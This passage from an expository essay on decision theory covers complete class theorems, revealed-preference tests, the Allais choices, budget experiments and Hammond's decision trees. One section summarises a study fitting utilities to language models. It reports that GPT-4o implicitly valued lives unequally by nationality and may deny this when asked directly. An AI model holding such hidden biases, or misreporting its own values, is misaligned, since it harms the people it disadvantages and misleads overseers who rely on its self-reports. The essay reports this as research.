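with p between 0 and 1. These weights are the prior. Every point in the triangle lies on or below the line, so no option has an expected utility above c, and B has exactly c. When p = 1/2, for example, the line passes through B at x + y = 13, while A and C only reach 10.

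Because B is a corner, we can tilt the line around it without cutting into the triangle until the line touches A, at p = 2/3, or C, at p = 4/11. These two values are the ends of the range of priors. No such line exists for D, because the point (5, 5) lies above and to the right of D.

With three states the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, but the argument is the same. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) notes that the resulting prior may give some states zero probability. An agent with such a prior might choose a dominated policy. For example, if she is certain of state 1, she is indifferent between A and an option worth 10 in state 1 and 5 in state 2.

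With infinitely many states or actions, the theorem needs further conditions. Roughly, the set of policies must include its own limits, and small changes to a policy or a state must make only small differences to the results. Duanmu and Roy give a one-state example of what can go wrong without such conditions. A statistician must choose a number greater than 0 and at most 1, and loses that amount. Choosing half as much would always lose less, so every policy is dominated.

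In other infinite problems, an admissible policy may not be optimal for any prior, but may be a limit of policies that are each optimal for some prior. A standard example is estimating an unknown quantity by reporting one noisy measurement of it. No prior makes this policy exactly optimal, but it is the limit of the optimal policies for flatter and flatter priors. Duanmu and Roy prove a version of the theorem without the usual conditions by allowing a policy to fall infinitesimally short of the optimum.

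### Agents who only look like expected-utility maximisers

An agent whose choice passes Wald's test may not have a prior. Suppose an agent assigns no probabilities and picks the option with the best worst case. From A, B and C she picks B, which guarantees her 6. If she can also use mixtures, she does better with a 10/11 chance of B and a 1/11 chance of C, which is worth 70/11, or about 6.36, in both states. An observer who assumed that she maximised expected utility would conclude that her probability of state 1 was exactly 4/11.

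Kuzmics (2017) makes the general point in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility theory, yet always choose as if she maximised expected utility.

A related result suggests that choosing a whole policy can hide a conflict that separate decisions would reveal. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, study traders who are averse to ambiguity, meaning they avoid options whose chances they don't know. In a simplified version of their example, an asset is worth either 1 or −1, and its price is equally likely to be −0.4 or 0.4, regardless of the asset's value. A trader can buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing, and her utility is the money she makes. She thinks the probability that the asset is worth 1 lies between 1/4 and 3/4, and she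 judges each option by its worst expected gain over that range.

At a price of −0.4, buying has an expected gain between −0.1 and 0.9, and selling between −0.9 and 0.1. Either could lose money on average, so she does nothing. The same reasoning leads her to do nothing at 0.4. An expected-utility maximiser would do nothing only if the asset's expected value equalled its price. That can't be true at both prices, because the price carries no information about the value. Watching her at both prices would therefore show that she doesn't maximise expected utility.

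Suppose she has to choose a policy before she learns the price. Buying at −0.4 and selling at 0.4 gains her 0.4 on average, whether the asset is worth 1 or −1. This policy strictly dominates doing nothing, so she chooses it, as would an expected-utility maximiser who thought both values equally likely. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that this happens for a wide class of ambiguity-averse traders. They assume the traders obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms when the chances are known, and never choose a policy that another single policy strictly dominates.

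An observer who sees what an agent did, but not the policy behind it, can rule out still less. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) describes a chief executive who can invest 1 in each of two rounds and gets back 4 if she completes both and conditions are good. She invests once and pulls out, which loses 1 whether conditions are good or bad, while staying out would have lost nothing. If she had decided in advance to do this whatever happened, no prior could justify it. But she may have planned to invest once and continue only if the news was good, and then received bad news.

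An observer can infer more from many firms than from one. A firm that completes the project in good conditions gains 2 and one that pulls out loses 1, so investing at the start is worthwhile only if the chance of pulling out is at most 2/3. If more than two-thirds of firms pulled out in this way, they couldn't all be maximising expected utility.

### When we don't know the utilities

The argument against D assumed that the numbers were utilities. If they were dollars, and the agent's utility was the square root of the amount, D would be worth 2 for certain, while A and C would each be worth about 3.16 in one state and 0 in the other. D would then be the best option for any p between about 0.37 and 0.63. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that, in general, the more risk-averse an agent is, the fewer of her actions an observer can rule out.

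If we know nothing about the utilities, a constant function fits any choice. Even if we exclude constant functions, some utility function still fits the choice of D if D leads to outcomes that A and C never produce. We can give those outcomes a utility of 1 and all others 0, which makes D the only best option for every prior.

Excluding constant utility functions matters when the options share outcomes, as they did for the mother with one treat. Her coin toss is optimal only if both outcomes have the same utility, so no remaining function makes it optimal.

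Greinecker and Kuzmics give an example in which even this isn't enough. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each white or black, in unknown proportions. An agent can bet on drawing white from the first urn, white from the second, or black from the second, all for the same prize. Whatever she believes about the second urn, she must think one of the bets on it has at least a 50% chance of winning. So if she wants the prize but takes the 49% chance on the first urn, no prior can explain her choice. But a utility function that ranks the prize below getting nothing can. If she considers white and black equally likely in the second urn, the bet on the first gives her the best chance of losing, 51%. Her choice therefore refutes expected utility only if we know that she wants to win.

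The result also depends on which states we include. Grabiszewski (2016), in *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory*, points out that an observer can't see which states an agent has in mind and has to assume them, so anyone who rejects the theory should check whether the agent's choices would fit it under a different set of states. For instance, D might be worth 20 in a third state where A and C are worth nothing. An agent who gives that state a probability of 10%, and each of the others 45%, values D at 5.6 and A and C at 4.5 each.

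### Ranking events under one act

Choosing an act reveals so little that we might try to learn more from how the agent feels about the act she has already chosen. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, imagine a researcher, Eve, who has submitted a paper to a journal, which may accept it, reject it or ask for a revision. Her act is fixed, so the state determines which of these outcomes she gets.

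Eve can no longer choose anything, but she can still rank events by how much she would like to learn that they had happened. She may hope that Alice rather than Bob handles her paper, if Alice is more likely to accept it. Samet and Schmeidler call such a ranking a desirability relation. A probability function P and a utility function u represent it if Eve ranks each event E by her expected utility given that E happens:

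Σ P(c | E) · u(c), summed over the outcomes c

Their main theorem is that a desirability relation has such a representation if and only if it satisfies seven axioms. Three of them adapt Savage's P1, P5 and P6 from acts to events. Another requires that once she knows the outcome, further details don't matter, so "accepted" is exactly as good as "accepted by Alice". A fifth requires her to rank "E or F" between E and F when the two can't both happen. A sixth requires her to rank two events equally if their outcomes have the same relative likelihoods, a condition expressed through her rankings of pairs of outcomes.

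The last axiom concerns how we infer probabilities from the ranking. Suppose E and F are equally desirable, and H is better than both and can't happen together with either. If "E or H" is better news than "F or H", then F must be more likely than E, because it dilutes the good news more. The axiom requires this comparison to give the same result whichever H we use.

Even a complete ranking of all these events leaves Eve's probabilities and utilities open. Samet and Schmeidler give two pairs that represent the same ranking, shown here with Eve's outcomes:

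| | Rejection | Revision | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First pair: utility | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second pair: probability | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second pair: utility | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |

If an event has expected utility a under the first pair, it has 3a/(1 + 2a) under the second. This increases with a, so both pairs rank the events in the same order. For example, "accepted or rejected" and "revision" both have expected utility 1/2 under the first pair and 3/4 under the second. The second Eve is more optimistic but gains less utility from getting an acceptance instead of a revision. Samet and Schmeidler prove that all the pairs that fit a given ranking can be arranged in order of optimism, with the utilities offsetting it in this way. The pairs all give the same probabilities conditional on a single outcome, such as the chance that Alice handled the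 paper given that the journal accepted it.

Eve's rankings under other acts can distinguish the two pairs. Suppose we also know how she would rank events under an act that switched acceptance and rejection, so that she got an acceptance exactly where the journal in fact rejects her paper. Consider the event that the outcome isn't a revision. Under the first pair, this event is still worth 1/2, the same as a revision. Under the second pair, it is now worth 1/4, because the states that now lead to acceptance have a probability of 1/6 and those that now lead to rejection have a probability of 1/2. A revision is still worth 3/4. If Eve is indifferent between this event and a revision, the second pair is wrong.

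Samet and Schmeidler's final theorem covers rankings of events under every act that makes each outcome possible. The rankings must agree on which events are impossible and on which of two equally desirable events is more likely, and the ranking of two events must depend only on the outcomes the act assigns within them. If so, a single pair of probability and utility functions represents all the rankings, apart from the choice of zero and unit for utility.

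Eve's choice of journal provides none of this evidence. Samet and Schmeidler say that desirability isn't choice data, and suggest collecting it from people's reports or perhaps from brain measurements. An agent can have many attitudes to one act, but choosing it doesn't reveal them. The rankings that would identify Eve's utilities also concern acts like the one that switches acceptance and rejection, which, like some of the acts in Savage's omelet example, are impossible to perform.

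### The theorem as a reason to maximise expected utility

The complete class theorem might also bear on whether an agent *should* maximise expected utility. In *Complete Class*, Abram Demski (2018) argues that the theorem is a better foundation for expected utility than money pumps are. Nobody may ever offer an agent the trades that a money pump relies on, and Demski sees no reason why someone who cares only about consequences should make her real decisions fit hypothetical ones. But a dominated policy is worse than something she could do instead right now. In his example, an agent considers an option worth 2 in both states, although an even mix of options worth (1, 10) and (10, 1) would give her an expected 5.5 in both. If this argument works, it applies even to an agent who makes only one choice.

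Demski restricts the argument to finitely many states and actions. In its basic form, it also assumes that the agent has numerical utilities, knows how likely each observation is in each state, and can randomise with known probabilities. He tries to remove these last three assumptions:

- To avoid assuming the chances of observations, he makes the observation part of the state, as we did with the forecast in the first umbrella table. Each state then determines what the agent observes.
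- To derive the utilities, he has the agent rank lotteries within each state and applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
- To avoid assuming independence or given probabilities, he makes the coins part of the world too, so that a state also specifies how they land. He claims that an agent who violates independence then ends up with a dominated policy. He also drops continuity, at the price of allowing infinite utilities.

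He only sketches the last of these steps. The second again requires the large set of comparisons that the argument was supposed to avoid, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs a ranking of every lottery, and selecting one policy doesn't supply that ranking. Without utilities, we can't say that the mixture is better than the option worth 2 in both states. In each state the mixture is a gamble between a good outcome and a bad one, and an agent might reasonably prefer a guaranteed outcome in between. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) makes a similar objection, that the complete class theorem assumes from the start that agents have a utility function.

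Demski originally claimed that every admissible policy is optimal under some prior that gives every state a positive probability. A commenter gave a counterexample, which Demski accepted. An agent has to state a probability that a coin will land heads, and loses the square of her error. Stating 0 is admissible, because any other answer does worse if the coin lands tails. But if her prior gave heads any positive probability, she would do better on average by stating that probability, so stating 0 is optimal only if she is certain of tails. The counterexample needs infinitely many possible answers, because the original claim is true when there are finitely many actions.

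Another objection in the comments is harder to address. The theorem shows that we can *rationalise* any undominated choice as maximising expected utility, but the agent may have made it some other way. The agent who chose B for its worst case had no prior, and Wald's theorem gives her no reason to adopt one, because no available policy dominates hers. Demski replied that he basically agreed.

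## From the 1950s: testing expected utility on a short list of choices

If we know nothing about an agent's utilities, some utility function fits almost any single choice she makes, but there may be none that fits two of her choices together. The best-known example is a pair of hypothetical choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

### Allais's two choices

Allais asked people to choose between lotteries A and B, and then between C and D. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* gives a simplified version in euros:

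| | Nothing | 1 million | 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Most people choose A and D. If an expected-utility maximiser prefers A to B, then

u(1m) > 0.01 · u(0) + 0.89 · u(1m) + 0.10 · u(5m)

Subtracting 0.89 · u(1m) from both sides gives

0.11 · u(1m) > 0.10 · u(5m) + 0.01 · u(0)

If she also prefers D to C, then

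0.90 · u(0) + 0.10 · u(5m) > 0.89 · u(0) + 0.11 · u(1m)

and subtracting 0.89 · u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 · u(5m) + 0.01 · u(0) > 0.11 · u(1m)

So 0.11 · u(1m) would have to be both greater and less than the same number, and no utility function fits both choices. Each choice by itself fits many utility functions. If we set u(0) to 0 and u(5m) to 1, choosing A fits any u(1m) above 10/11 (about 0.91), and choosing D fits any u(1m) below it.

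With only three outcomes, a choice between two lotteries works like a standard gamble and shows at most whether u(1m) is above or below some threshold. If two choices have different thresholds, such as 0.6 and 0.8, only one of the four possible pairs of answers is inconsistent (above 0.8 but below 0.6). Allais's choices share a threshold, so two of the four pairs are inconsistent, including the pair that most people give.

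Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, explain this geometrically. If we draw the lotteries over three outcomes as points in a triangle, an expected-utility maximiser's indifference curves are parallel straight lines, and only their slope can vary from one maximiser to another. The line from A to B is parallel to the line from C to D, so both choices depend on how the slope of the indifference curves compares with the slope of these two lines.

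*On The Independence Axiom* argues that the usual answers are rational, and that we should therefore give up the independence axiom. Choosing B means giving up a guaranteed million, which makes its 1% chance of nothing matter more. Someone choosing between C and D has no guarantee to lose, since she will probably get nothing either way.

A defender of expected utility could instead describe the outcomes more finely, as we did for the mother with one treat. Suppose getting nothing after turning down a sure million has a utility of −1 rather than 0. Choosing A then only requires u(1m) to be above 0.09/0.11, or about 0.82, so a value of 0.85 fits both choices. But the more freely we redescribe outcomes, the fewer choices the theory rules out.

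### A test for any list of comparisons

In 1975 Peter Fishburn gave a condition that covers any finite list of comparisons between lotteries. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, explain how it works. We write each comparison as a pair, with the preferred lottery on the left. We then give each pair a weight, mix all the lotteries on the left in those proportions, and do the same on the right. If the two mixtures are the same lottery, no utility function fits, because the mixture on the left would need a higher expected utility than the one on the right. If no set of weights produces this result, some utility function does fit. (The list can include pairs where the agent may be indifferent, as long as at least one strict preference has a positive weight.)

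In Allais's case, an even mix of A and D gives a 45% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of 1 million and a 5% chance of 5 million. An even mix of B and C gives exactly the same chances.

Fishburn's condition also determines when a single choice can conflict with every utility function. If an agent picks one lottery from a menu, that lottery is on the left of every pair, so the left-hand mixture is just that lottery. The conflict therefore arises only if she strictly prefers a lottery that is a mixture of ones she turned down. The mother's coin toss is such a mixture, so her preference for it conflicts with every utility function. None of the walker's four policies is a mixture of the others, so each was the best policy for some walker.

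### Choices from a budget

Economists often study purchases rather than choices between two lotteries. Suppose someone has a sum of money to spend on two assets, H and T, before a coin toss. Each unit of H pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and each unit of T pays $1 if it lands tails. A bundle of 2 units of H and 4 of T, written (2, 4), is an act that pays $2 on heads and $4 on tails.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem about finite lists of purchases of any kind. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) explains it. A purchase reveals a preference for the bundle bought over every other bundle the buyer could have afforded. The preference is strict if the other bundle would have cost less. Under Afriat's condition, now known as the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a buyer who reveals a preference for bundle x over bundle y, directly or through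 a chain of such preferences, must not also reveal a strict preference for y over x. The two purchases below violate this condition.

| Price of H | Price of T | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | (2, 4) | $10 | $8 |
| $2 | $1 | (4, 2) | $10 | $8 |

Each time, the buyer could have had the other bundle and kept $2.

Afriat's theorem is that a list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function fits it. The theorem excludes constant functions by requiring that some bundle close to any given one always be better. To find a function that fits, we look for a utility V for each purchase and a positive number λ for the value of an extra dollar at that purchase. For any two purchases j and k, these numbers must satisfy

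V(j) ≤ V(k) + λ(k) · (cost of bundle j at k's prices − cost of bundle k)

In the example the bracket is −2 both ways round, so each bundle would need a lower utility than the other.

If such numbers exist, we can use them to build an increasing, concave utility function. Concave means roughly that extra units are worth less and less. So if a list of purchases fits any utility function of the kind Afriat allows, it also fits a concave one.

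One purchase can't violate GARP, but it can violate expected utility if we know the chances. Suppose the coin is fair and the buyer prefers more money to less. When she paid $10 for (2, 4), she could have paid $8 for (4, 2), which gives her the same 50% chance of $4 and 50% chance of $2. Polisson and colleagues point out that with equal chances, an expected-utility maximiser never buys more of the pricier asset than of the cheaper one. This test is weak, since someone who picked a random point on this budget line would fail it only a third of the time.

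### When we don't know the probabilities

If the coin may be biased, (2, 4) could be a sensible purchase for someone who expects tails. We can fit any single purchase that includes some of each asset. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of her money splits her budget between the assets in proportion to the probability that each pays. This buyer spent $2 on H and $8 on T, which is the best purchase for an agent with logarithmic utility who thinks the chance of tails is 80%.

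Two purchases can be enough to rule out every combination of probabilities and utilities, at least if we assume that the buyer is risk-averse:

| | Price of H | Price of T | Bundle bought | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | (3, 2) | $8 |
| Tuesday | $1 | $2 | (8, 10) | $28 |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because Tuesday's bundle would have cost $26 on Monday. But on Monday she bought more H than T even though H cost twice as much. A risk-averse agent gains less from an extra dollar on heads than on tails if she already has more money on heads, so she would do this only if she thought heads at least twice as likely as tails. By the same reasoning, she would make her Tuesday purchase only if she thought tails at least twice as likely as heads.

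In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a general test of whether purchases fit expected utility with a concave utility function. We list pairs of quantities from the data, with the larger quantity on the left. Each purchase must appear equally often on the left and on the right, and so must each state. For each pair, we divide the price of the left-hand quantity by the price of the right-hand one. We then multiply the ratios for all the pairs. The purchases fit if and only if the product is at most 1 for every such list. Here we can pair Monday's 3 units of H with its 2 units of T, and Tuesday's 10 units of T with its 8 units of H. Both price ratios are 2, so the product is 4 and the purchases fail the test.

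The balancing rules cancel out the buyer's probabilities and the differences between her budgets, neither of which we can observe. A single purchase always passes because the rules would require every quantity on the left to appear equally often on the right, so the quantities on the left couldn't all be larger.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes this condition as a version of Savage's theorem for finite data. Testing the condition requires only a list of purchases and prices, not a ranking of every act. A computer can do this with linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities.

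### Three purchases that fail together

Echenique and Saito assume risk aversion, so a buyer might fail their test only because she likes to gamble. Without that assumption, a purchase is harder to reduce to a finite number of comparisons, because even a small budget contains infinitely many bundles.

Polisson and colleagues do this by listing every amount that appears in the data, adding zero, and considering only bundles made up of those amounts. If the probabilities are known, the test becomes a finite set of linear inequalities whose unknowns are the utilities of the listed amounts. They prove that any solution extends to a utility function for all amounts. Roughly, we can give any other amount the utility of the nearest listed amount below it, then smooth out the steps. This works because rounding down never makes an affordable bundle unaffordable. The published version, *Revealed Preferences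 over Risk and Uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2020), calls the method GRID, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) uses it to test expected utility.

One of their examples involves three purchases with a fair coin. With numbers filled in, it looks like this:

| Price of H | Price of T | Bundle bought | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | (4, 4) for $12 | (6, 3) for $12 |
| $2 | $1 | (6, 6) for $18 | (4, 10) for $18 |
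| $10 | $3 | (3, 10) for $60 | (4, 6) for $58 |

Since heads and tails are equally likely, we can leave out the probabilities and compare sums of utilities:

- u(4) + u(4) ≥ u(6) + u(3)
- u(6) + u(6) ≥ u(4) + u(10)
- u(3) + u(10) > u(4) + u(6)

The three left-hand sides add up to u(3) + 2u(4) + 2u(6) + u(10). The right-hand sides add up to the same total, so the three inequalities can't all be true. But any two of the purchases fit some utility function, so an observer who missed one of them would have no evidence against expected utility.

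All three purchases fit rank-dependent utility, a theory in which an agent can give an outcome more weight because it is the worse one. The buyer could be treating the worse outcome of a fair coin flip as if it had a 2/3 chance.

### When more choices determine the utility function

A list of choices can pass all these tests and still fit many different utility functions. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, ask when further choices narrow them down to one. In their model, an experimenter, Alice, asks a subject, Bob, to choose between more and more pairs of options. After each question, she picks any preference ranking that fits his answers so far. They prove that her rankings converge to a single one under these main conditions:

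- The options she asks about come as close as we like to every possible option.
- She eventually asks about every pair of the options she uses.
- She considers only rankings in which a small change to the options can always break a tie, and this class of rankings contains its own limits.

The last condition is needed because Alice can never prove from Bob's choices that he isn't indifferent. Suppose Bob chooses between numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger, but Alice never asks about 0. After any finite number of questions, his answers also fit a ranking in which 0 is as good as 1, and the worst number is a tiny one that she hasn't asked about yet. If Alice keeps picking rankings like this, they converge to one in which Bob is indifferent between 0 and everything else. More generally, unless Alice restricts the rankings she considers, she can always find a series of them that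 fits all his answers and converges to total indifference.

Expected utility supplies a suitable restriction. For any fixed, finite set of prizes, the expected-utility rankings of lotteries meet the last condition, as long as we exclude total indifference. So if Bob maximises expected utility, enough choices between lotteries will identify his utilities.

Chambers and colleagues also allow Bob to make mistakes, as long as he picks his preferred option more than half the time. Alice then picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of his answers. Her estimate still converges, but their proof guarantees only very slow convergence. With three prizes, random questions and an error rate safely below one half, halving the margin of error multiplies the number of questions their bound requires by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. This bound is an upper limit from a general proof, and a real experiment might need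 far fewer questions. By contrast, one more standard gamble halved the range for the walker, who made no mistakes.

Economists can also recover a utility function from a demand schedule, which specifies what someone would buy at every combination of prices and budget. Suppose the coin is fair, H costs $1 and T costs $2, and a risk-averse investor spends $12 on (6, 3). At her best bundle, the last dollar she spends on each asset must add the same expected utility. Writing u′ for the extra utility per dollar, we get

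u′(6) / u′(3) = 1/2

The function u(x) = log x satisfies this equation, but so does u(x) = −2^(−x/3). A larger budget at the same prices would distinguish them. With $24, an investor with the logarithmic function buys (12, 6), while one with the other function buys (10, 7). The full demand schedule contains a separate choice for every possible budget, so it gives this kind of ratio for every pair of amounts she might buy. These ratios determine how steep her utility function is everywhere, and therefore the function itself, apart from its zero and unit. Polisson and colleagues cite a 1981 paper by Philip Dybvig and Heraklis Polemarchakis as an example of this approach, and note that the approach in effect assumes an infinite data set.

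### Fifty budgets each

In 2007, Syngjoo Choi, Raymond Fisman, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv published an experiment in which 93 Berkeley undergraduates each divided 50 budgets between two assets like H and T. The two states were equally likely for 47 of the students and had chances of 1/3 and 2/3 for the other 46. The students knew the chances, and the prices varied at random.

Almost nobody makes 50 such choices without an inconsistency, so economists measure how inconsistent each person is. Afriat's efficiency index is the fraction of each budget that remains after we shrink all of a person's budgets by the same proportion, just enough to remove the contradictions. The buyer who chose (2, 4) and then (4, 2) spent $10 each time when she could have had the other bundle for $8, so her index is 0.8. A person with an index of 0.95 wastes at most 5% of her money, judged by the utility function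 that best fits her choices.

Polisson and colleagues applied their test to the students' choices. These are the numbers who passed, out of 93:

| | Exactly | At 0.95 | At 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some utility function fits | 16 | 61 | 75 |
| Expected utility fits | 2 | 30 | 48 |

Random choices would not have produced these results. Choi and colleagues' method simulates 25,000 subjects who choose at random, and practically none of them satisfied even GARP at 0.90. Fewer than a third of the students passed for expected utility at 0.95, but that test was demanding.

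Expected utility fitted 30 of the 47 students at 0.90 when the chances were equal, but only 18 of 46 when the chances were unequal. Rank-dependent utility fitted 33 of those 46, which suggests that many of them were distorting the probabilities. How many people fail also depends on how we measure error. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) develops another measure of distance from expected utility. Its statistical test, which relies on some auxiliary assumptions, rejects expected utility at moderate rates.

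Dembo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with three equally likely states, again with 50 budgets per person. At the 0.95 threshold, some utility function fitted 63.1% of their subjects. Only 28.0% also respected stochastic dominance, which requires a person to prefer one lottery to another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money and a better chance of reaching some. Expected utility fitted 16.1%.

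For every person who passed the dominance test but violated expected utility, about six failed the dominance test. Dembo and colleagues conclude that violations of independence are small compared with violations of more basic requirements. Allais-style experiments can't show this, because their designs usually assume those requirements hold and offer only choices that test independence. The result is also a problem for rank-dependent utility and most other alternatives to expected utility, which give up independence but keep dominance.

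### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have begun to use similar methods on AI systems. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each one. Since 500 descriptions form 124,750 pairs, they asked only about the pairs that a selection procedure picked as most informative.

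They then fitted a model from psychology named after Louis Thurstone, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 1/2, for example, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

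Mazeika and colleagues found that these utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would form cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1%. The researchers sampled the answers independently, so the models couldn't have avoided cycles by checking their earlier answers.

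The fitted utilities can reveal patterns that no single answer shows. By comparing outcomes that involved different numbers of lives, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly.

Choices between guaranteed outcomes establish only a ranking, so the distances between these utilities depend on the Thurstone model's assumption about randomness. Under that assumption, a less consistent preference means that two utilities are close together or highly variable. Mazeika and colleagues checked the distances by adding lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were another outcome, then compared it with the average utility of the lottery's prizes.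 The gap was smaller for more capable models, including when the models had to estimate the chances themselves, as with an election result. This is evidence that the distances are meaningful, but a shrinking average error is a weaker result than passing an exact test such as Fishburn's.

The format of the questions also limits what we can conclude. A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't indicate that it has no preference. If it always answers "A" to a question, even when the options are swapped, averaging over the two orders makes it look indifferent. The choices are also hypothetical, so the answers have no consequences. When Mazeika and colleagues instead asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

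## 1988 to 1990: whether a plan is one choice or a series

The walker who decides on Sunday evening how to respond to each forecast can still change her mind on Monday morning. Decision theorists represent problems like hers as decision trees. A tree has decision nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and chance nodes, where something outside the agent's control determines the branch. Every path ends in an outcome. The walker's tree starts with a chance node for the forecast. A decision node follows each forecast, and a chance node for the weather follows each decision.

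She can work out the lottery that each of her four policies leads to and pick the best one, which turns the whole tree into a single choice, or she can wait for the forecast and decide then. An expected-utility maximiser does equally well either way. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond used the difference between the two approaches to defend the independence axiom. The economist Mark Machina (in 1989) and the philosopher Edward McClennen (in 1990) argued that an agent can safely violate independence if she sticks to the plan she made at the start.

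### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived expected utility from an agent's behaviour in decision trees. His theorem is about a rule that names at least one acceptable branch at every decision node of every tree. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, gives a simpler version for trees with known chances, which has four premises:

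- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree with outcomes from a given set, including trees that are entirely hypothetical.
- Positive probability: every branch at a chance node has a probability above zero.
- Consistency: at any decision node, the rule accepts the same branches as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both.

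An agent who follows such a rule behaves as if she had a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. Conversely, any such ranking produces a rule that meets the premises.

To get expected utility, Hammond adds continuity, which roughly means that if a branch is acceptable at chances as close as we like to some value, it is also acceptable at that value. Without this premise, an agent might always maximise her chance of the best outcome and consider the second-best outcome only to break ties. Her ranking would satisfy independence, but no utility function would represent it.

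### Three versions of one gamble

We can see how the premises yield independence from a simple case in Gustafsson (2022), *Money-Pump Arguments*. An agent prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way. Consider how she would choose in three trees:

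- Bare choice: she chooses between $1 million and a coin flip for $3 million.
- Late choice: someone rolls a die. On a 5 or 6 she gets nothing. On a 1, 2, 3 or 4 she chooses between $1 million and the coin flip.
- Early choice: the die works the same way, but she must choose before the roll what she will get on a 1, 2, 3 or 4.

When she reaches the decision node in the late choice, the rest of the tree is the same as the bare choice, so consistency requires her to choose the same way in both. The late and early choices offer the same two lotteries, a 2/3 chance of $1 million and a 1/3 chance of $3 million, so consequentialism requires the same result in both. She must therefore choose the same way in the bare and early choices, but she takes the million in the bare choice and the coin flip in the early one.

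The same argument works for any two lotteries, any third lottery mixed with each, and any probability α above zero of reaching the choice between the first two. The premises therefore imply the independence axiom.

If α could be zero, the argument would imply that the agent is indifferent between all options. Her choice on a branch with no chance of occurring doesn't affect her overall lottery, so if we judge her choices by the lotteries they lead to, every option on that branch is acceptable. By consistency, every option would also be acceptable in the bare choice. Hammond therefore removes such branches from his trees. In a later paper, *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, he acknowledges that his earlier work could not treat zero-probability events satisfactorily.

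A similar argument rules out cycles. Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and picks A when all three are available. We can give her a tree where she either takes B at once or moves on to a choice between A and C. Consequentialism requires her to end up with A, but at the second node she would pick C. If she picks B or C from the full menu, we can build a similar tree.

Completeness needs much less argument, because the rule must always accept at least one branch. In the comments on Grilo (2026), *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, which summarises the theorem, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that this shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour with a complete ranking. An agent who can't compare two options and picks one arbitrarily behaves just like an agent who considers them equally good.

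### One utility function across events

Hammond's original theorem also covers trees in which the agent learns that an event with no given probability has occurred. The premises then yield a separate ranking of lotteries for each event, and a version of Savage's sure-thing principle connects these rankings.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, sets out what more we need for a single utility function. If the rankings are continuous and the agent strictly ranks at least three outcomes in each state, we can find a value v(s, y) for each outcome y in each state s, such that the agent ranks acts by the sum of these values across the states. Each value combines a probability with a utility. For our original walker, the very comfortable stroll might have a value of 0.6 on a dry day and 0.4 on a wet one. As we saw, more than one set of probabilities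 and utilities fits these values.

Hammond separates the two by assuming that one overall ranking of lotteries applies in every state. We can then write

v(s, y) = a(s) + r(s) · u(y)

where a(s) and r(s) depend only on the state. The probability of a state is its r(s) divided by the total for all states, so the walker's probability of rain is 0.4/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.4. This version doesn't require every outcome to be possible in every state, so it avoids some of the impossible acts in Savage's theory.

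Hammond's argument still requires a huge number of choices. Even our simple derivation of independence needed three trees. An agent who only ever faces the late choice makes one decision, and no option she takes would break the premises. Hammond defends the unrestricted domain by arguing that a complete theory should cover any problem that might arise. That is a reason for a theory to cover every tree, but an observer who sees an agent act in one tree doesn't learn from that what she would do in the others.

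### A money pump for independence

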